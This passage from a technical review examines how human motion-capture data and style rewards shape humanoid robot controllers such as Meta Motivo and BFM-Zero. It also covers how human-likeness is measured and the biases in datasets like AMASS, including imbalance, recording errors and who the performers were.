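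A direct test would add the style reward to TD3 and change nothing else, but Tirinzoni and colleagues did not report one. The robot dog experiment made this comparison, and the style reward removed the violent gait, but that experiment used a different body and had no raters.

Two details of the Meta Motivo study support the regulariser explanation. First, TD3's reward penalised large control actions, which FB-CPR's code did not, so TD3 had a direct incentive to move calmly but still moved unnaturally. Second, the published training settings indicate that TD3, like FB-CPR, began most of its episodes in recorded poses. Merel and colleagues had found that such starting poses alone can make a gait more natural, but they were apparently not enough in this experiment.

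ASE, another controller in the comparison, also trains with a discriminator on the same clips but represents its behaviours differently. In the published frames of one combined task, walking with both hands at medium height, ASE moved naturally but held its hands too high. TD3 scored well but moved unnaturally, and FB-CPR moved naturally and did the task. Both controllers with a discriminator therefore moved naturally, though this is only one task, described by the paper's own team. The example also illustrates a drawback of regularising toward data, since a controller can move naturally and still do the wrong thing.

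Removing the motion data from FB-CPR shows little about how the regulariser affects the choice between two competent walks, because the plain forward-backward algorithm that remains never learned to walk. It earned only 10 per cent of the best baseline's reward and reached none of the poses. It learned roughly how to stand up but could not stay standing. Tirinzoni and colleagues explain that its only means of discovering varied behaviour was random noise in its actions.

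METRA, which rewards a controller for learning behaviours that differ from one another, failed in another way. The humanoid lay on the floor in many different positions. This satisfied the objective, so the humanoid had no incentive to learn to stand. When the team restricted METRA to the velocity of the pelvis, the humanoid travelled in various directions. A learner with 69 joint targets to set apparently needs some indication of which variations matter, and recorded movement is one way to provide it.

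Motion data therefore helped FB-CPR find competent behaviour as well as choose among competent behaviours. To test how much the regulariser adds once good experience is available, the team trained an offline version of the forward-backward algorithm, without the discriminator, on all 30 million transitions that an FB-CPR agent had collected. It still performed substantially worse than FB-CPR. This suggests that the regulariser did more than provide good experience, but the comparison does not isolate the discriminator's effect because learning from fixed data has its own difficulties.

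The data's role as a tie-breaker matters most in the comparison with TD3, because TD3 could find high-scoring behaviour without a motion prior. In the rater study for that comparison, 50 people judged 45 pairs of videos, giving 2,250 opinions, but each task had only one pair. The study therefore shows clearly how people saw those particular videos, but not how much the result would change with another training run.

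The raters also sometimes called FB-CPR human-like on tasks that they thought it had failed. Nobody asked them which behaviour they would have wanted from the reward, so a vote for human-likeness is only indirect evidence of what the designer intended. That inference is more reasonable for walking and standing, because the people who write such rewards probably want ordinary human movement. For fast crawling, the reward had a clear aim, and FB-CPR mostly failed to achieve it.

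### BFM-Zero and later controllers

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a real robot, the Unitree G1. They describe the discriminator as affecting both style and exploration, which is consistent with the plain algorithm's failure. They also had to add six hand-written penalties for abrupt changes of action, contact between body parts, badly oriented feet, rolled ankles, slipping feet and approaching joint limits. Motion data contains no information about which joint angles will damage a particular robot.

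The robot often did things that nobody had prompted. When it was given only a code for standing with its arms out to the sides and then shoved hard, it drew in its arms, took several quick running steps, slowed down and opened its arms again. Li and colleagues attribute such natural recoveries mostly to the learning algorithm, the reward for human-likeness and the penalties. Training had also included random pushes, which may explain why the robot lacked the weakness to pushes that Yang and colleagues found in their imitation policies.

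Reward prompts were the least reliable kind of prompt. To prepare the controller for the real world, Li and colleagues varied masses, friction and other conditions during training and withheld information that a real robot cannot sense. The resulting controller was 2.5 per cent worse than an idealised version at following clips, 10.7 per cent worse at reaching poses and 25.9 per cent worse on rewards. The team suspects that rewards that are usually zero magnify small errors, and that the varied conditions make it harder to compute a good code.

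One reward could also produce several behaviours. For a task that involved raising the arms, different random samples of stored states led to different codes and visibly different ways of doing the task. The motion data had narrowed the range of possible behaviours, but which of the remaining ones appeared depended on sampling noise, much as it depended on the random seed for Heess and colleagues' humanoid.

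Li and colleagues then changed which states they used to compute the code. The robot did better with recorded states on tasks well represented in the recordings, such as moving forward, backward and sideways, and better with states from its own training experience on less standard tasks, such as rotating and crouching. The policies were the same in both cases, so the recorded data can favour familiar behaviour through the calculation of the code, without further influence from the discriminator.

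The choice of recordings mattered more than their quantity. Li and colleagues trained their main controller on LAFAN1, a dataset of 40 long recordings totalling 2.4 hours. Training on a 6.5-hour selection from AMASS instead lowered scores on rewards. Their explanation is that the movements in LAFAN1 are closer to most of the test tasks. The comparison used one training run per setting, but it is the most direct evidence from this line of work that the benefit depends on how well the data match the task.

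Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero receive information only about the robot's own body, so a reward cannot refer to a box or a staircase. One successor, *I-BFM* (2026), adds the movement of objects and the state of contacts, so a reward can specify where an object should go. Another, *P-BFM* (2026), adds perception of the terrain, so the reward sets the general intention and the policy adapts the movement to the ground. In *METATRON*, Tessler, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prompt their controller with partial goals instead of rewards. These goals can combine a velocity, a target for one hand and a cue for movement style, so a designer can specify some style preferences that a plain task reward would leave to the data.

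In *Latent Jacobian Steer*, Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026) used BFM-Zero for tasks unlike anything in its training. In one task, the robot had to lift a shutter, pass under it and stand up on the other side. The team left the controller unchanged and compared three ways of searching for a solution. When the search added corrections directly to the joint targets, the robot "hacks the task by crawling on its torso". When it varied only the behaviour codes, the robot never lifted the shutter. The team's own method proposes a change to the joint targets, then finds a change to the behaviour code that makes the controller produce approximately that movement. In the best run, the robot lifted the shutter, crossed on its feet and stood up.

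The controller still generated every command in the successful run, so the coordination it had learned from human motion limited what the search could do. This kept the robot from crawling on its torso but let it do something new. The team also had to define each stage of the task, watch the results and tighten any definition that allowed an unintended outcome.

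## What "human-like" means and how it is measured

The raters who preferred Meta Motivo judged only whether a movement looked human. Researchers also call movement human-like when it resembles the training data, when its joint angles and forces fall within the human range, or when it is what the designer would have wanted. A controller can meet one of these standards and fail another, so a human-likeness score means little unless readers know which standard it uses.

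### Four claims

| Claim | Standard of comparison | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| It matches the data | The recordings used in training | Statistical distance between two sets of movements |
| It looks human | The people who watch it | Ratings, or choices between two videos |
| It agrees with human biomechanics | Measurements of people moving | Joint angles, ground forces, muscle activity, energy use |
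| It does what the designer wanted | The designer's intention | The designer's own verdict |

A controller can match the data perfectly and still produce movement that looks wrong, because recordings contain errors. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) introduces MotionCritic, a network that predicts which movements people will prefer. When its developers ranked 1,190 recorded clips by predicted quality, they found that the lowest-ranked clips were faulty.

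A human body can also produce movement that looks robotic. In *Towards Motion Turing Test*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) filmed people imitating humanoid robots and showed raters only the body movement. The scores for the imitators partly overlapped with those for the robots, and in some pairs of dances the person and the robot scored almost the same. Every joint angle and force in the imitators' clips came from a human body, although the imitators were not moving as people normally dance.

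A humanoid could run forward with the joint angles, ground forces and energy use of a trained athlete and still fail at its task if the designer wanted it to run backward.

### Matching the data and pleasing viewers

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is a common measure of how well generated movements match recorded ones. A network converts each movement into a list of numbers, and FID compares the averages and spreads of these lists between the generated and recorded sets. FID scores whole sets, so it cannot identify a single bad movement.

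MotionCritic's developers collected judgements of individual movements instead. A generative model produced groups of four 2.5-second movements from the same instruction, and ten annotators chose the most natural one in each of 18,260 groups. When all ten judged the same 312 groups, they were unanimous on 82 per cent. The annotators agreed much more closely than the two raters in the HumanoidBench audit did on naturalness, probably because they were looking for obvious faults such as jitter, sliding feet and twisted limbs.

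Their choices supplied 52,563 ordered pairs for training and testing. The critic learned to give each movement a score C such that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(C(B) − C(A)))

A lead of two points therefore corresponds to an 88 per cent chance that people prefer A. On test pairs, the critic picked the preferred movement 85 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The best simple rule, which checks contact with the ground, was right 72 per cent of the time, and average joint distance from a recorded movement with the same label was right 63 per cent of the time.

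The developers then used the critic to fine-tune the generative model. Viewers increasingly preferred the results, but FID rose from 0.13 to 0.50 over 800 training steps, which means the movements matched the data less well. Continued fine-tuning also made the model worse at following instructions. The share of movements that counted as the requested action stayed at 98 per cent for the first 600 steps, then fell to 88 per cent by step 800. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* also warns against using the critic both to train a model and to evaluate it.

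In *HumanTracker*, a benchmark released in August, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for simulated robots. They recorded about 153 hours of movement by 24 professional performers, retargeted it to a humanoid with 29 motorised joints, and ran four existing controllers to follow the recordings. Six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics then watched pairs of controllers following the same stretch of up to five seconds and chose the better one. The team used about 12,000 such pairs to train and test HumanScore, a learned measure of quality.

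| Measure | Agreement with the researchers' choices |
|---|---|
| HumanScore | 90.8% |
| Error in joint speeds | 84.0% |
| Error in joint angles | 80.5% |
| Agreement of foot contacts | 78.8% |
| Average joint acceleration | 69.3% |

Closeness to the recording is a useful guide to what people prefer, but it can mislead. On movements that involve objects or surroundings, the controller TWIST2 followed the recording more closely than SONIC did, with an average joint error of 0.111 radians against 0.128. But HumanScore gave TWIST2 28 points out of 100 and SONIC 55. A sliding foot or a badly timed step barely changes average joint error, but viewers notice it at once.

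HumanScore measures how stably and cleanly a robot follows a given movement, which is narrower than its name suggests. Liu and colleagues told the raters to consider falls and loss of balance first, then jitter, sliding feet, consistency of locomotion and, last, naturalness. The network also receives the recording as an input, so a stable robot that did the same task in a different but equally natural way could score badly.

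### The Motion Turing Test

In the Motion Turing Test, Li and Liu's team compared people with robots directly, using 1,000 five-second clips of 15 kinds of action, half of them of people and half of humanoids. Ten volunteers performed 365 of the human clips, and the rest came from the internet. The robot clips covered 11 models, with 257 showing real machines and 243 showing simulations. To hide metal shells and exposed joints, the team converted every video into the same plain, computer-generated human body. Thirty annotators spent more than 500 hours in total rating each clip from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (indistinguishable from a person). The team discarded the ratings of five annotators because they differed too much from the others.

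The table gives average scores for people and real robots.

| Action | People | Robots | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping | 4.43 | 1.20 | 3.23 |
| Boxing | 3.76 | 1.23 | 2.53 |
| Running | 3.73 | 1.47 | 2.26 |
| Table tennis | 4.33 | 2.09 | 2.24 |
| Standing | 3.80 | 1.97 | 1.83 |
| Walking | 3.92 | 2.61 | 1.31 |
| Dancing | 3.47 | 2.26 | 1.21 |

Robots fell furthest short in fast movements that need quick changes of balance and limb position. Real people did not come close to 5 either, averaging only 3.13 when skiing, so a robot's score is best compared with the human score for the same action. Raters scored how human each clip looked rather than guessing whether it came from a person or a robot, so the averages do not measure how often a robot would pass as a person.

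The software that converted the videos was built for people, and it may have changed the robots' scores by smoothing away some robotic movement or introducing errors. The simulated robots scored higher than the real ones, but the simulated clips replayed recorded human motion retargeted to a robot, so the higher scores could come from simulation, from copying a person, or from both.

The gap may also be closing. Li and colleagues separately tested the XPeng IRON, a humanoid released in November 2025, and annotators rated its movement 4.36 on average. That is higher than the average for real people walking in the main dataset, although the clips were different.

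### Vision-language models as judges

Human ratings are slow to collect, so developers would like a vision-language model to supply them. Li and colleagues tested this on their clips. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores had a rank correlation of 0.14 to 0.23 with the human scores, depending on the prompt. Qwen3-VL-Plus gave every clip the same score. A small network trained on the human ratings reached 0.68.

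In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) asked four vision-language models to rate the gait of a simulated humanoid in about 100 clips, and all four gave higher scores to jerkier movement. The correlation between score and joint acceleration ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 and averaged 0.66. They attribute this to the models interpreting large, energetic limb movements as confident walking and small, smooth ones as stiffness.

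The evidence that the models reward jerkiness is weaker than these correlations suggest. The clips came from two policies, one much jerkier than the other, so any other visible difference between the policies could have produced the same result. The models' scores also showed almost no agreement on individual episodes. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues trained policies to hold the torso upright and swing the arms symmetrically, without controlling jerkiness. Joint acceleration was five to six times as high as with their own method, but the average scores were nearly the same, at 4.8 to 5.0 compared with 4.9. The scorer neither rewarded nor penalised jerkiness in that test.

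A high score from a vision-language model does not show that a movement is smooth. Smoothness is easy to calculate from the simulator's data, so no such model is needed to measure it. Newer models than those in the two studies may judge movement better.

None of these benchmarks measures whether a movement is what the designer wanted. The HumanoidBench audit comes closest, because its raters judged whether the humanoid did the task the way they expected.

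### Natural walking without recordings

Designers may not need recordings of human motion to get natural movement. But Zuo and colleagues found with their 700-muscle model that a realistic body alone is not enough. Two other projects had more success by adding a few general principles.

Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, rewarded a humanoid for moving at a target speed, staying upright, keeping to a straight line and using little torque. They also added a penalty for asymmetry:

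asymmetry = sum over states s of ‖ π(s) − mirror( π( mirror(s) ) ) ‖²

Here π(s) is the policy's average action in state s, and "mirror" swaps left and right. The penalty is zero if the policy always responds to a mirrored state with the mirrored action. It allows asymmetric poses, so a humanoid carrying 10 kilograms in its right hand could still compensate by moving its left side more vigorously.

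A strong penalty on torque usually ruins training, because the easiest way to save effort is to stand still or fall slowly. Yu and colleagues solved this with invisible supports that pushed the body forward and kept it from tipping sideways. They gradually weakened these supports during training and then removed them. On a simplified two-legged body, the symmetry penalty cut the average torque in walking from 2.98 to 2.01 and the relative difference between the legs from 0.11 to 0.02.

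The humanoid's symmetry and low effort are unsurprising because the objective encouraged both. Its arm movements are more informative because nothing in the reward referred to arms. At 5 metres per second, it swung its arms to counteract the rotation caused by its legs. At 1.5 metres per second, its arms hung mostly slack and swung little. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the movement still looked less natural than in the best work based on motion capture.

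Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking*, worked with bodies driven by 18 to 90 simulated muscles and compared the results with measurements of people. Their reward was

reward = speed − effort − pain

The speed term reaches its maximum at 1.2 metres per second. The effort penalty includes the cube of each muscle's activity, abrupt changes in the muscle signals and the number of muscles active at once. "Pain" covers joints pressing against their limits and ground forces above 1.2 times body weight. The team increased the effort penalty's main weight only while the model was walking well, to keep the penalty from ruining training.

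Schumacher and colleagues measured the share of the gait cycle during which the average hip, knee and ankle angles stayed within one standard deviation of human data. The best policies reached 73 per cent for a model with 22 muscles, 50 per cent for one with 90, and 43 per cent for one with 80 muscles in a different simulator. A perfect score is not a realistic target, because if joint angles vary between people according to a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person would stay within that range only about 68 per cent of the time. They also note that a fairly natural gait can score low if its angles are slightly shifted.

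Saving energy is not enough to make a gait human-like. Without the pain term, the model could save muscle effort by locking its knees backward against their limits, and its gait matched human walking least well. Replacing the effort term with estimates of metabolic energy or energy per distance sometimes produced low muscle activity, but the movement was further from human data.

The policies never received human recordings during training, but the team used average human gait cycles to tune the reward weights and to select the most human-like policy from ten training runs. The experiment shows that a short list of physical penalties can produce nearly natural walking, but not that someone without data on human walking would have found the right list.

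These experiments help show which human habits are useful. If a feature appears in run after run without motion recordings or a reward term that encourages it, it has a physical reason, at least for that body and that reward. A single run is not enough, because the gait of Heess and colleagues' humanoid varied with the random seed. A feature's absence is weaker evidence, since a useful habit may fail to appear because the model lacks elastic tendons, for example, or because training got stuck.

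### Four tests for inherited bias

Four tests can help to establish whether a feature of a humanoid's movement is an inherited bias.

The most direct method is to ask the designer. The designer should see two behaviours that both do the task, one with the feature and one without, and say whether the difference matters. Asking which behaviour looks more human would measure human-likeness, not whether the feature matters to the designer.

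To find out whether a feature of a policy's motion comes from the data, a researcher can mirror or rebalance the recordings and train again. Mirroring swaps left and right in every clip, and rebalancing changes how often each kind of movement appears. If the feature changes to match, it comes from the data. The test requires several training runs because a policy can develop a left or right bias by chance.

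Changing the body tests whether a habit still has a physical reason. In preliminary trials, Yu and colleagues' humanoid hopped when they made its legs much stronger, so a gait that suits one body may not suit another. If a habit serves no purpose on the new body but remains, the motion data are probably why it persists.

The remaining test is to complete the reward by adding the suspected reason for the feature, such as low effort, or the missing instruction, such as a direction, and then to train without motion data. If the feature appears, the fuller reward also favours what the recordings had supplied. If a different behaviour appears and the designer prefers it, the recordings were steering the policy away from it.

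The table applies the tests to three features and marks which outcomes researchers have measured.

| Test | Arm swing | Running direction | Preferred hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the designer | Reasoning: wanted in an animated person, perhaps not in a robot carrying a tray | Reasoning: usually forward | Reasoning: often no preference |
| Mirror or rebalance the data | Reasoning: more clips with still arms should reduce the swing | Reasoning: more backward clips should make backward running more common | Reasoning: mirroring should switch the hand |
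| Change the body | Reasoning: very light arms would do little to balance the legs | Reasoning: a body with identical front and back would favour neither direction | Reasoning: a stronger left arm would give a reason to use it |
| Complete the reward | Measured: with low effort and symmetry, arms swing in running but little in walking | Measured: humanoids move backward when the reward specifies it | Measured for legs only: a symmetry penalty makes left and right nearly equal |

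Arm swing in running therefore has a physical reason, and a designer who wants efficient running has grounds to keep it. The case for arm swing in walking is less clear. It did not emerge in Yu and colleagues' simulation, but that simulation used a single simplified body, and Schumacher and colleagues' models had no arms. Cheng and colleagues' robot reached its goals without a style reward for its arms, so that task did not require human arm movement. Whether arm swing in a walking robot is an inherited bias depends mainly on what the designer wants the arms to do.

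A designer can get backward movement by asking for it, as the Meta Motivo experiment showed. Yu and colleagues' humanoid also walked backward, with the same reward weights as for walking forward. Rebalancing the directions in the data would show how much of the forward default comes from the recordings, but none of these experiments did that.

Hand preference should be the easiest of the three to test, because a symmetric robot can earn the same reward with either hand. If most of the recorded people are right-handed and the robot favours its right hand, training on mirrored clips should make it favour the left. None of these experiments measured this. The test would need several runs with different random seeds, because training alone can produce a strong preference, as it did for the forehand in Cheng and colleagues' tennis policies. A preference that changes with the seed comes from training,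 while one that changes only when the clips are mirrored comes from the data.

A symmetry penalty like Yu and colleagues' could remove the preference without new recordings. If the robot used its right hand to reach for an object on its right, it would use its left hand for the same object mirrored to its left. But if the robot stands symmetrically and the object is exactly in the middle, the situation is its own mirror image. The penalty then pushes the policy toward using both hands or neither, so a designer who wants the robot to use one hand has to specify which.

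## Biases that come from what was recorded

Handedness is only one of the biases a policy can learn from motion data. The policy can also favour a movement because many clips contain it. The data can lack movements that a task needs, include poses that nobody actually took, and over-represent some kinds of people. Fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, removing faulty clips can remove whole types of movement.

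### What AMASS contains

Laboratories recorded the datasets in AMASS for their own purposes, and Mahmood and colleagues note that such datasets often focus narrowly on one class of movement. One of the smallest contains eight minutes of a single person, recorded for a study of finger motion. When AMASS was published, five of its fifteen datasets supplied 92 per cent of the recorded time.

| Dataset | People | Clips | Minutes | Share of time | Share of clips |
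|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIT | 55 | 4,233 | 662 | 27% | 37% |
| CMU | 97 | 2,030 | 559 | 22% | 18% |
| BioMotion | 111 | 3,130 | 542 | 22% | 27% |
| Eyes Japan | 12 | 795 | 385 | 15% | 7% |
| MPI HDM05 | 4 | 219 | 148 | 6% | 2% |
| Ten others | 67 | 1,044 | 192 | 8% | 9% |

The last two columns differ because some datasets have much longer clips than others. How often a movement appears in training therefore depends partly on how the data is sampled. Cheng and colleagues draw short windows uniformly over time, which would give the twelve Eyes Japan performers 15 per cent of the samples. *CALM* (2023), a method for animated characters, draws every clip with equal probability, which would give them 7 per cent.

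In *PHUMA*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) sorted the clips in several datasets by type of movement and described AMASS as centred on walking. A few types, such as reaching, turning and walking, dominate AMASS and the smaller LAFAN1, while others, including bending and squatting, are missing from at least one of them.

### Common movements win ties

When several behaviours earn the same return, regularisation keeps them in the proportions they had in the data, so the one the laboratories recorded most becomes the default. This default is often what the designer wants, as it probably was when Meta Motivo ran forward. But the proportions mostly reflect what the laboratories were studying, which may not match how often people make each movement or what the designer wants.

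Rare movements can also suffer during learning. *Neural Categorical Priors for Physics-Based Character Control* (2023) reports that a policy trained to copy a whole collection may fail to reproduce rare clips such as combinations of punches, which are also harder to perform than walking. The paper's remedy is to draw each clip with a probability proportional to

(1 − R)ᵃ

where R is the reward, from 0 to 1, that the policy currently earns for following the clip, and a sets how strongly training concentrates on difficult clips. With a at 2, a clip that the policy follows with a reward of 0.5 comes up 25 times as often as one with a reward of 0.9.

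This works only if the difficult clips are sound. If a clip contains a pose that the body cannot reach, its reward stays low and training keeps sampling it. Applying the same rule to the data behind a style reward would also make difficult movements look more typical, so the style reward would start to favour them when the task reward is equal.

A designer can instead choose the proportions directly. If backward running makes up 5 per cent of the data, sampling each of those clips 19 times as often raises its share to half. But choosing the proportions means stating a preference that the reward left out, and repeating the same few clips adds no new performers or variations.

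Conditioning the prior on the command removes some of these choices. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy for the Unitree G1 with three clips: a walk, a run, and a fall followed by getting up. The discriminator for walking and running also receives the commanded speed as a fraction v of the maximum. Its recorded examples come from the run with probability v and from the walk with probability 1 − v, so the length of each clip does not affect the mixture. A separate discriminator, trained only on the third clip, takes over when the body tilts beyond a fixed threshold. The real robot got up from its front and its back, walked, and then ran.

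Lu and colleagues did not train a version with a single shared prior, so their results do not show how much the conditioning helped. Cheng and colleagues compared conditioned and unconditioned priors on box carrying. With a prior conditioned on the positions of the box and its destination, the robot set the box down at the goal in 83 per cent of episodes. The figure was 55 per cent with an unconditioned prior and 43 per cent with the task reward alone, although the three runs without a prior varied widely. Conditioning also helped in tennis, but neither experiment tested whether it corrects an imbalance in the clips.

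Conditioning a prior also determines only the parts of the motion that the condition specifies. A prior conditioned on commanded speed, for example, still takes its arm swing and preferred hand from the most common clips at that speed.

The usual remedy for an imbalance between left and right is to mirror the clips. Tripathi, Taheri and colleagues (2024) mirrored all the AMASS clips they used for *HUMOS*, a model of how body shape affects movement. This doubled the data and made every movement exactly as common as its reflection. Mirroring removes the imbalance but gives no information about which side the designer wanted, so if a policy has to use one hand, chance will determine which. Some mirrored clips may also be useless for the task, such as a left-handed forehand when the robot's racket is fixed to its right hand.

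### Rare and missing movements

A motion dataset can grow without covering more kinds of behaviour. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that any number of clips of people walking forward still represents one pattern of behaviour.

Lee and colleagues compared four datasets by training a G1 policy on each to follow reference movements. One dataset, Humanoid-X, consists of movements that software estimated from internet videos. Another, the team's own PHUMA, combines filtered video with motion capture. The team tested the policies on 504 videos they had recorded themselves, spread evenly over eleven types of movement. The robot had to stay within 15 centimetres of the reference.

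| Training data | Hours | All | Stationary | Angular | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAFAN1 | 2.4 | 28% | 47% | 28% | 20% | 11% |
| AMASS | 20.9 | 70% | 91% | 75% | 63% | 44% |
| Humanoid-X | 231.4 | 39% | 78% | 40% | 23% | 7% |
| PHUMA | 73.0 | 83% | 97% | 88% | 72% | 67% |

The policy trained on AMASS did worst on horizontal movement, even though walking dominates AMASS, so rarity cannot explain all the differences between types of movement. Small errors in position probably add up as a body travels. The same policy succeeded on 88 per cent of the horizontal clips when the limit was 50 centimetres.

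Comparing datasets on the same type of movement is more informative, but the datasets also differ in size and quality. Lee and colleagues separated some of these factors by splitting PHUMA according to source. Training on the video part gave a success rate of 86 per cent on held-out PHUMA clips, compared with 75 per cent for the motion-capture part, although the converted clips in both parts were of similar quality. The video part covers more types of movement but is also larger, so breadth may not explain the whole gain.

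Adding data did not always help. In another test, with a looser limit and a different conversion of the test videos, motion capture alone gave 86 per cent. Adding a third of the video data lowered this to 80 per cent, and adding all of it raised it to 90 per cent.

Some movements are missing from the training data because the recordings contain only the person. AMASS includes people sitting on chairs and climbing stairs, but not the chairs or stairs, so the performers appear to hover. Tripathi and colleagues removed every sequence in which the lowest point of the body was more than 25 centimetres above the ground in at least five frames. This is reasonable, because a policy cannot reproduce these movements without the objects that support the body, but it leaves little training data on how people use furniture or stairs.

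A policy that copies clips gets no practice at a movement missing from the data. A style reward makes the problem worse because it also penalises the policy for attempting the movement. This penalty may have contributed to Meta Motivo's weakness in moving along the ground.

### Collapse onto a few clips

A policy trained adversarially may not learn a movement even when the data include it. *AMP* reports that with a large and varied dataset, its policy tends to imitate only a small subset of the behaviours, and may miss others that would suit the task better. Researchers call this mode collapse.

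In the imaginary running dataset, 90 per cent of the data is running forward. Under AMP's style reward, a policy that always ran forward would earn almost as much as one that reproduced the data exactly. With a dataset this unbalanced, the reward barely penalises collapse, even when the discriminator works perfectly. If the data instead contained ten equally common movements, a policy that repeated one of them would earn 1 − (1/1.1)², or about 0.17 per step, compared with 0.75 for reproducing them all.

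When the dataset is balanced, collapse is a failure of training. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025) explains that a policy can settle on the few movements that reliably fool the discriminator. An ideal discriminator would lower the reward for an overused movement, but a real one may do so too slowly or too weakly. The policy also has little incentive to explore, because its first attempts at another clip will earn less reward than the movement it has already mastered.

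*Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (2022) changes both the discriminator's loss and its input. The new loss, based on the Wasserstein distance, still gives the policy useful feedback when the discriminator is fully trained, so the discriminator can learn to reject a policy that repeats only part of the reference motion. The discriminator also receives a longer run of successive states, which makes it harder for the policy to rely on a few safe transitions.

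In other methods, the discriminator's input identifies the clip the policy should copy. In *PADL* (2023), which controls animated characters through written instructions, the discriminator receives a code for one clip and learns to reject transitions from every other clip as well as from the policy. A natural walking step therefore receives little reward if the code is for a kick. The paper reports that this "can greatly reduce mode collapse". *CALM* uses a similar discriminator. Li and colleagues describe methods that use a label for each class of movement, which confines any collapse to variations within a class.

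These methods keep more of the recorded behaviours available, but they still need a way to choose among them. If several codes earn the same task reward, the reward doesn't determine which one to use.

### Errors in the recorded poses

A policy can copy some errors in motion recordings but not others. Feet can slide and joints can tremble in a simulator, so if the recordings contain sliding or jitter, the policy can earn style reward by reproducing them. Merel and colleagues' humanoid had jerking arms partly for this reason. But a foot cannot pass through a solid floor, nor one leg through the other. If the recordings contain such a pose, the policy has to either depart from the data and lose reward or strain toward a pose it cannot reach.

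Araújo and colleagues measured how much these errors matter when a robot follows a clip. They converted 21 LAFAN1 clips, lasting from five seconds to just over two minutes, for the G1 robot. They compared their own method, GMR, with two existing open methods, PHC and ProtoMotions, and with versions of the clips that the robot's manufacturer, Unitree, had made using a private method. They trained a separate policy on each version of each clip, using the same tracking reward. A trial succeeded only if the robot reached the end of the clip without its height or orientation straying too far from the reference.

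On 14 of the 21 clips, all four versions led to success rates above 98 per cent in the training simulator. The table gives the success rates for four of the other seven clips in a second simulator, which imitates the real robot's sensing errors and delays.

| Clip | PHC | ProtoMotions | GMR | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dance 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
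| Run, stop and go | 74% | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| Dance 5 | 100% | 100% | 51% | 100% |

The lowest scores came from visible errors in the motions. In the first two dances, PHC placed parts of the robot below the floor, by 60 centimetres in one case. In the run, ProtoMotions passed one leg through the other. In Dance 5, GMR introduced sudden jumps in the waist angle. These jumps occurred in only ten seconds of the 68-second clip, but the policy failed about half the time.

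A policy can stay upright to the end of a clip without following it closely. In the training simulator, the robot's body parts were on average 77 millimetres from their target positions with Unitree's versions, 104 with GMR's, 140 with ProtoMotions' and 248 with PHC's. A failure can also come from where the clip starts rather than from an error in the poses. On one turning clip converted with PHC, the success rate rose from 14 to 100 per cent when the clip began 49 frames later, from a pose that the robot could reach more safely.

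Movements estimated from video contain more errors, because the software often misjudges where the body is relative to the ground. Lee and colleagues therefore cut their clips into four-second pieces. They kept a piece only if the motion had no violent jerks, the feet touched the ground for enough of the time, the pelvis stayed between 0.6 and 1.5 metres high, and the body stayed balanced over its feet.

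The tests cut Humanoid-X from 231 hours to 62. Success on the team's own videos rose from 39 to 80 per cent. Each test on its own raised it to at least 74 per cent, so much of the damage seems to have come from clips that were faulty in several ways.

They also developed a retargeting method that penalises impossible joint angles, feet above or below the floor, and sliding. With this method, 90 per cent of contact frames had no sliding, compared with 55 per cent for a similar method without these penalties. On AMASS, where the original recordings are cleaner, policies improved only slightly. Success on the videos rose from 70 to 73 per cent. When the team converted the test videos with GMR instead and allowed errors of up to 50 centimetres, policies trained on four different conversions of AMASS all scored between 80 and 84 per cent.

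PHUMA's advantage carried over to a real G1. On 24 clips, the average position error was 34 millimetres with the PHUMA policy and 41 with the AMASS policy.

Filtering discards the movements in faulty clips along with the faults. The minimum pelvis height also excludes accurate recordings of people lying down or crouching deeply, so a designer who wants a robot to get up from the floor would have to find that data elsewhere. Testing on the held-out PHUMA clips cannot reveal this gap, because those clips passed the same filters. On the team's own videos, vertical movements had a success rate of 63 per cent when the jerk test was the only filter and 60 per cent when all four tests were used. That difference is too small to show whether the filtering reduced useful coverage.

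Both studies trained policies to follow individual reference movements. A faulty clip may do less harm in a style reward, because a policy can usually earn the reward by moving like the accurate clips instead. But if an error such as sliding feet appears in most of the data, the style reward will favour it.

### The performers

Motion datasets record whoever came to the laboratory. Tripathi and colleagues counted 274 male and 206 female performers in a later version of AMASS. Mahmood and colleagues' published summary lists people, clips and minutes for each source, but not age, health or handedness.

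Older people are especially scarce. *Understanding the Representation of Older Adults in Motion Capture Locomotion Datasets* (2025) found that none of the general-purpose datasets that report age includes an older adult. A few contain a small number of clips of walking in an "old" style. Clinical datasets do include older people (40 of the 138 participants in one study), but they cover narrower tasks, such as walking at a preferred speed or standing still.

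A dataset's number of performers can also overstate its variety. The 16 people in Eyes Japan and MPI HDM05 supply 533 minutes of AMASS, almost as much as the 111 people in BioMotion. The file names of the three clips that Lu and colleagues used identify only two performers, one of whom supplied both the run and the recovery from a fall.

A performer's build also affects how they move, and converting the recording for a robot can turn differences in build into errors. GMR multiplies each recorded position by the performer's height divided by a reference height. A shorter person's positions are already closer together, so this shrinks them twice. With a reference height of 1.8 metres, someone 1.5 metres tall produces targets (1.5/1.8)², or 0.69, times as high as those from someone 1.8 metres tall, although the robot is the same size. Lee and colleagues show that the robot can crouch when a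 short performer was standing upright, and that recordings of tall performers can leave it with locked knees and floating feet. Their method avoids this by giving the human model the robot's proportions before applying the recorded joint angles.

The recordings may also be more accurate for some groups than others. *The Cadaver in the Machine* (2024) reviewed studies that validate motion capture systems and found that only 12 per cent compared accuracy across people with different demographic or physical characteristics. Only two studies considered body type or weight.

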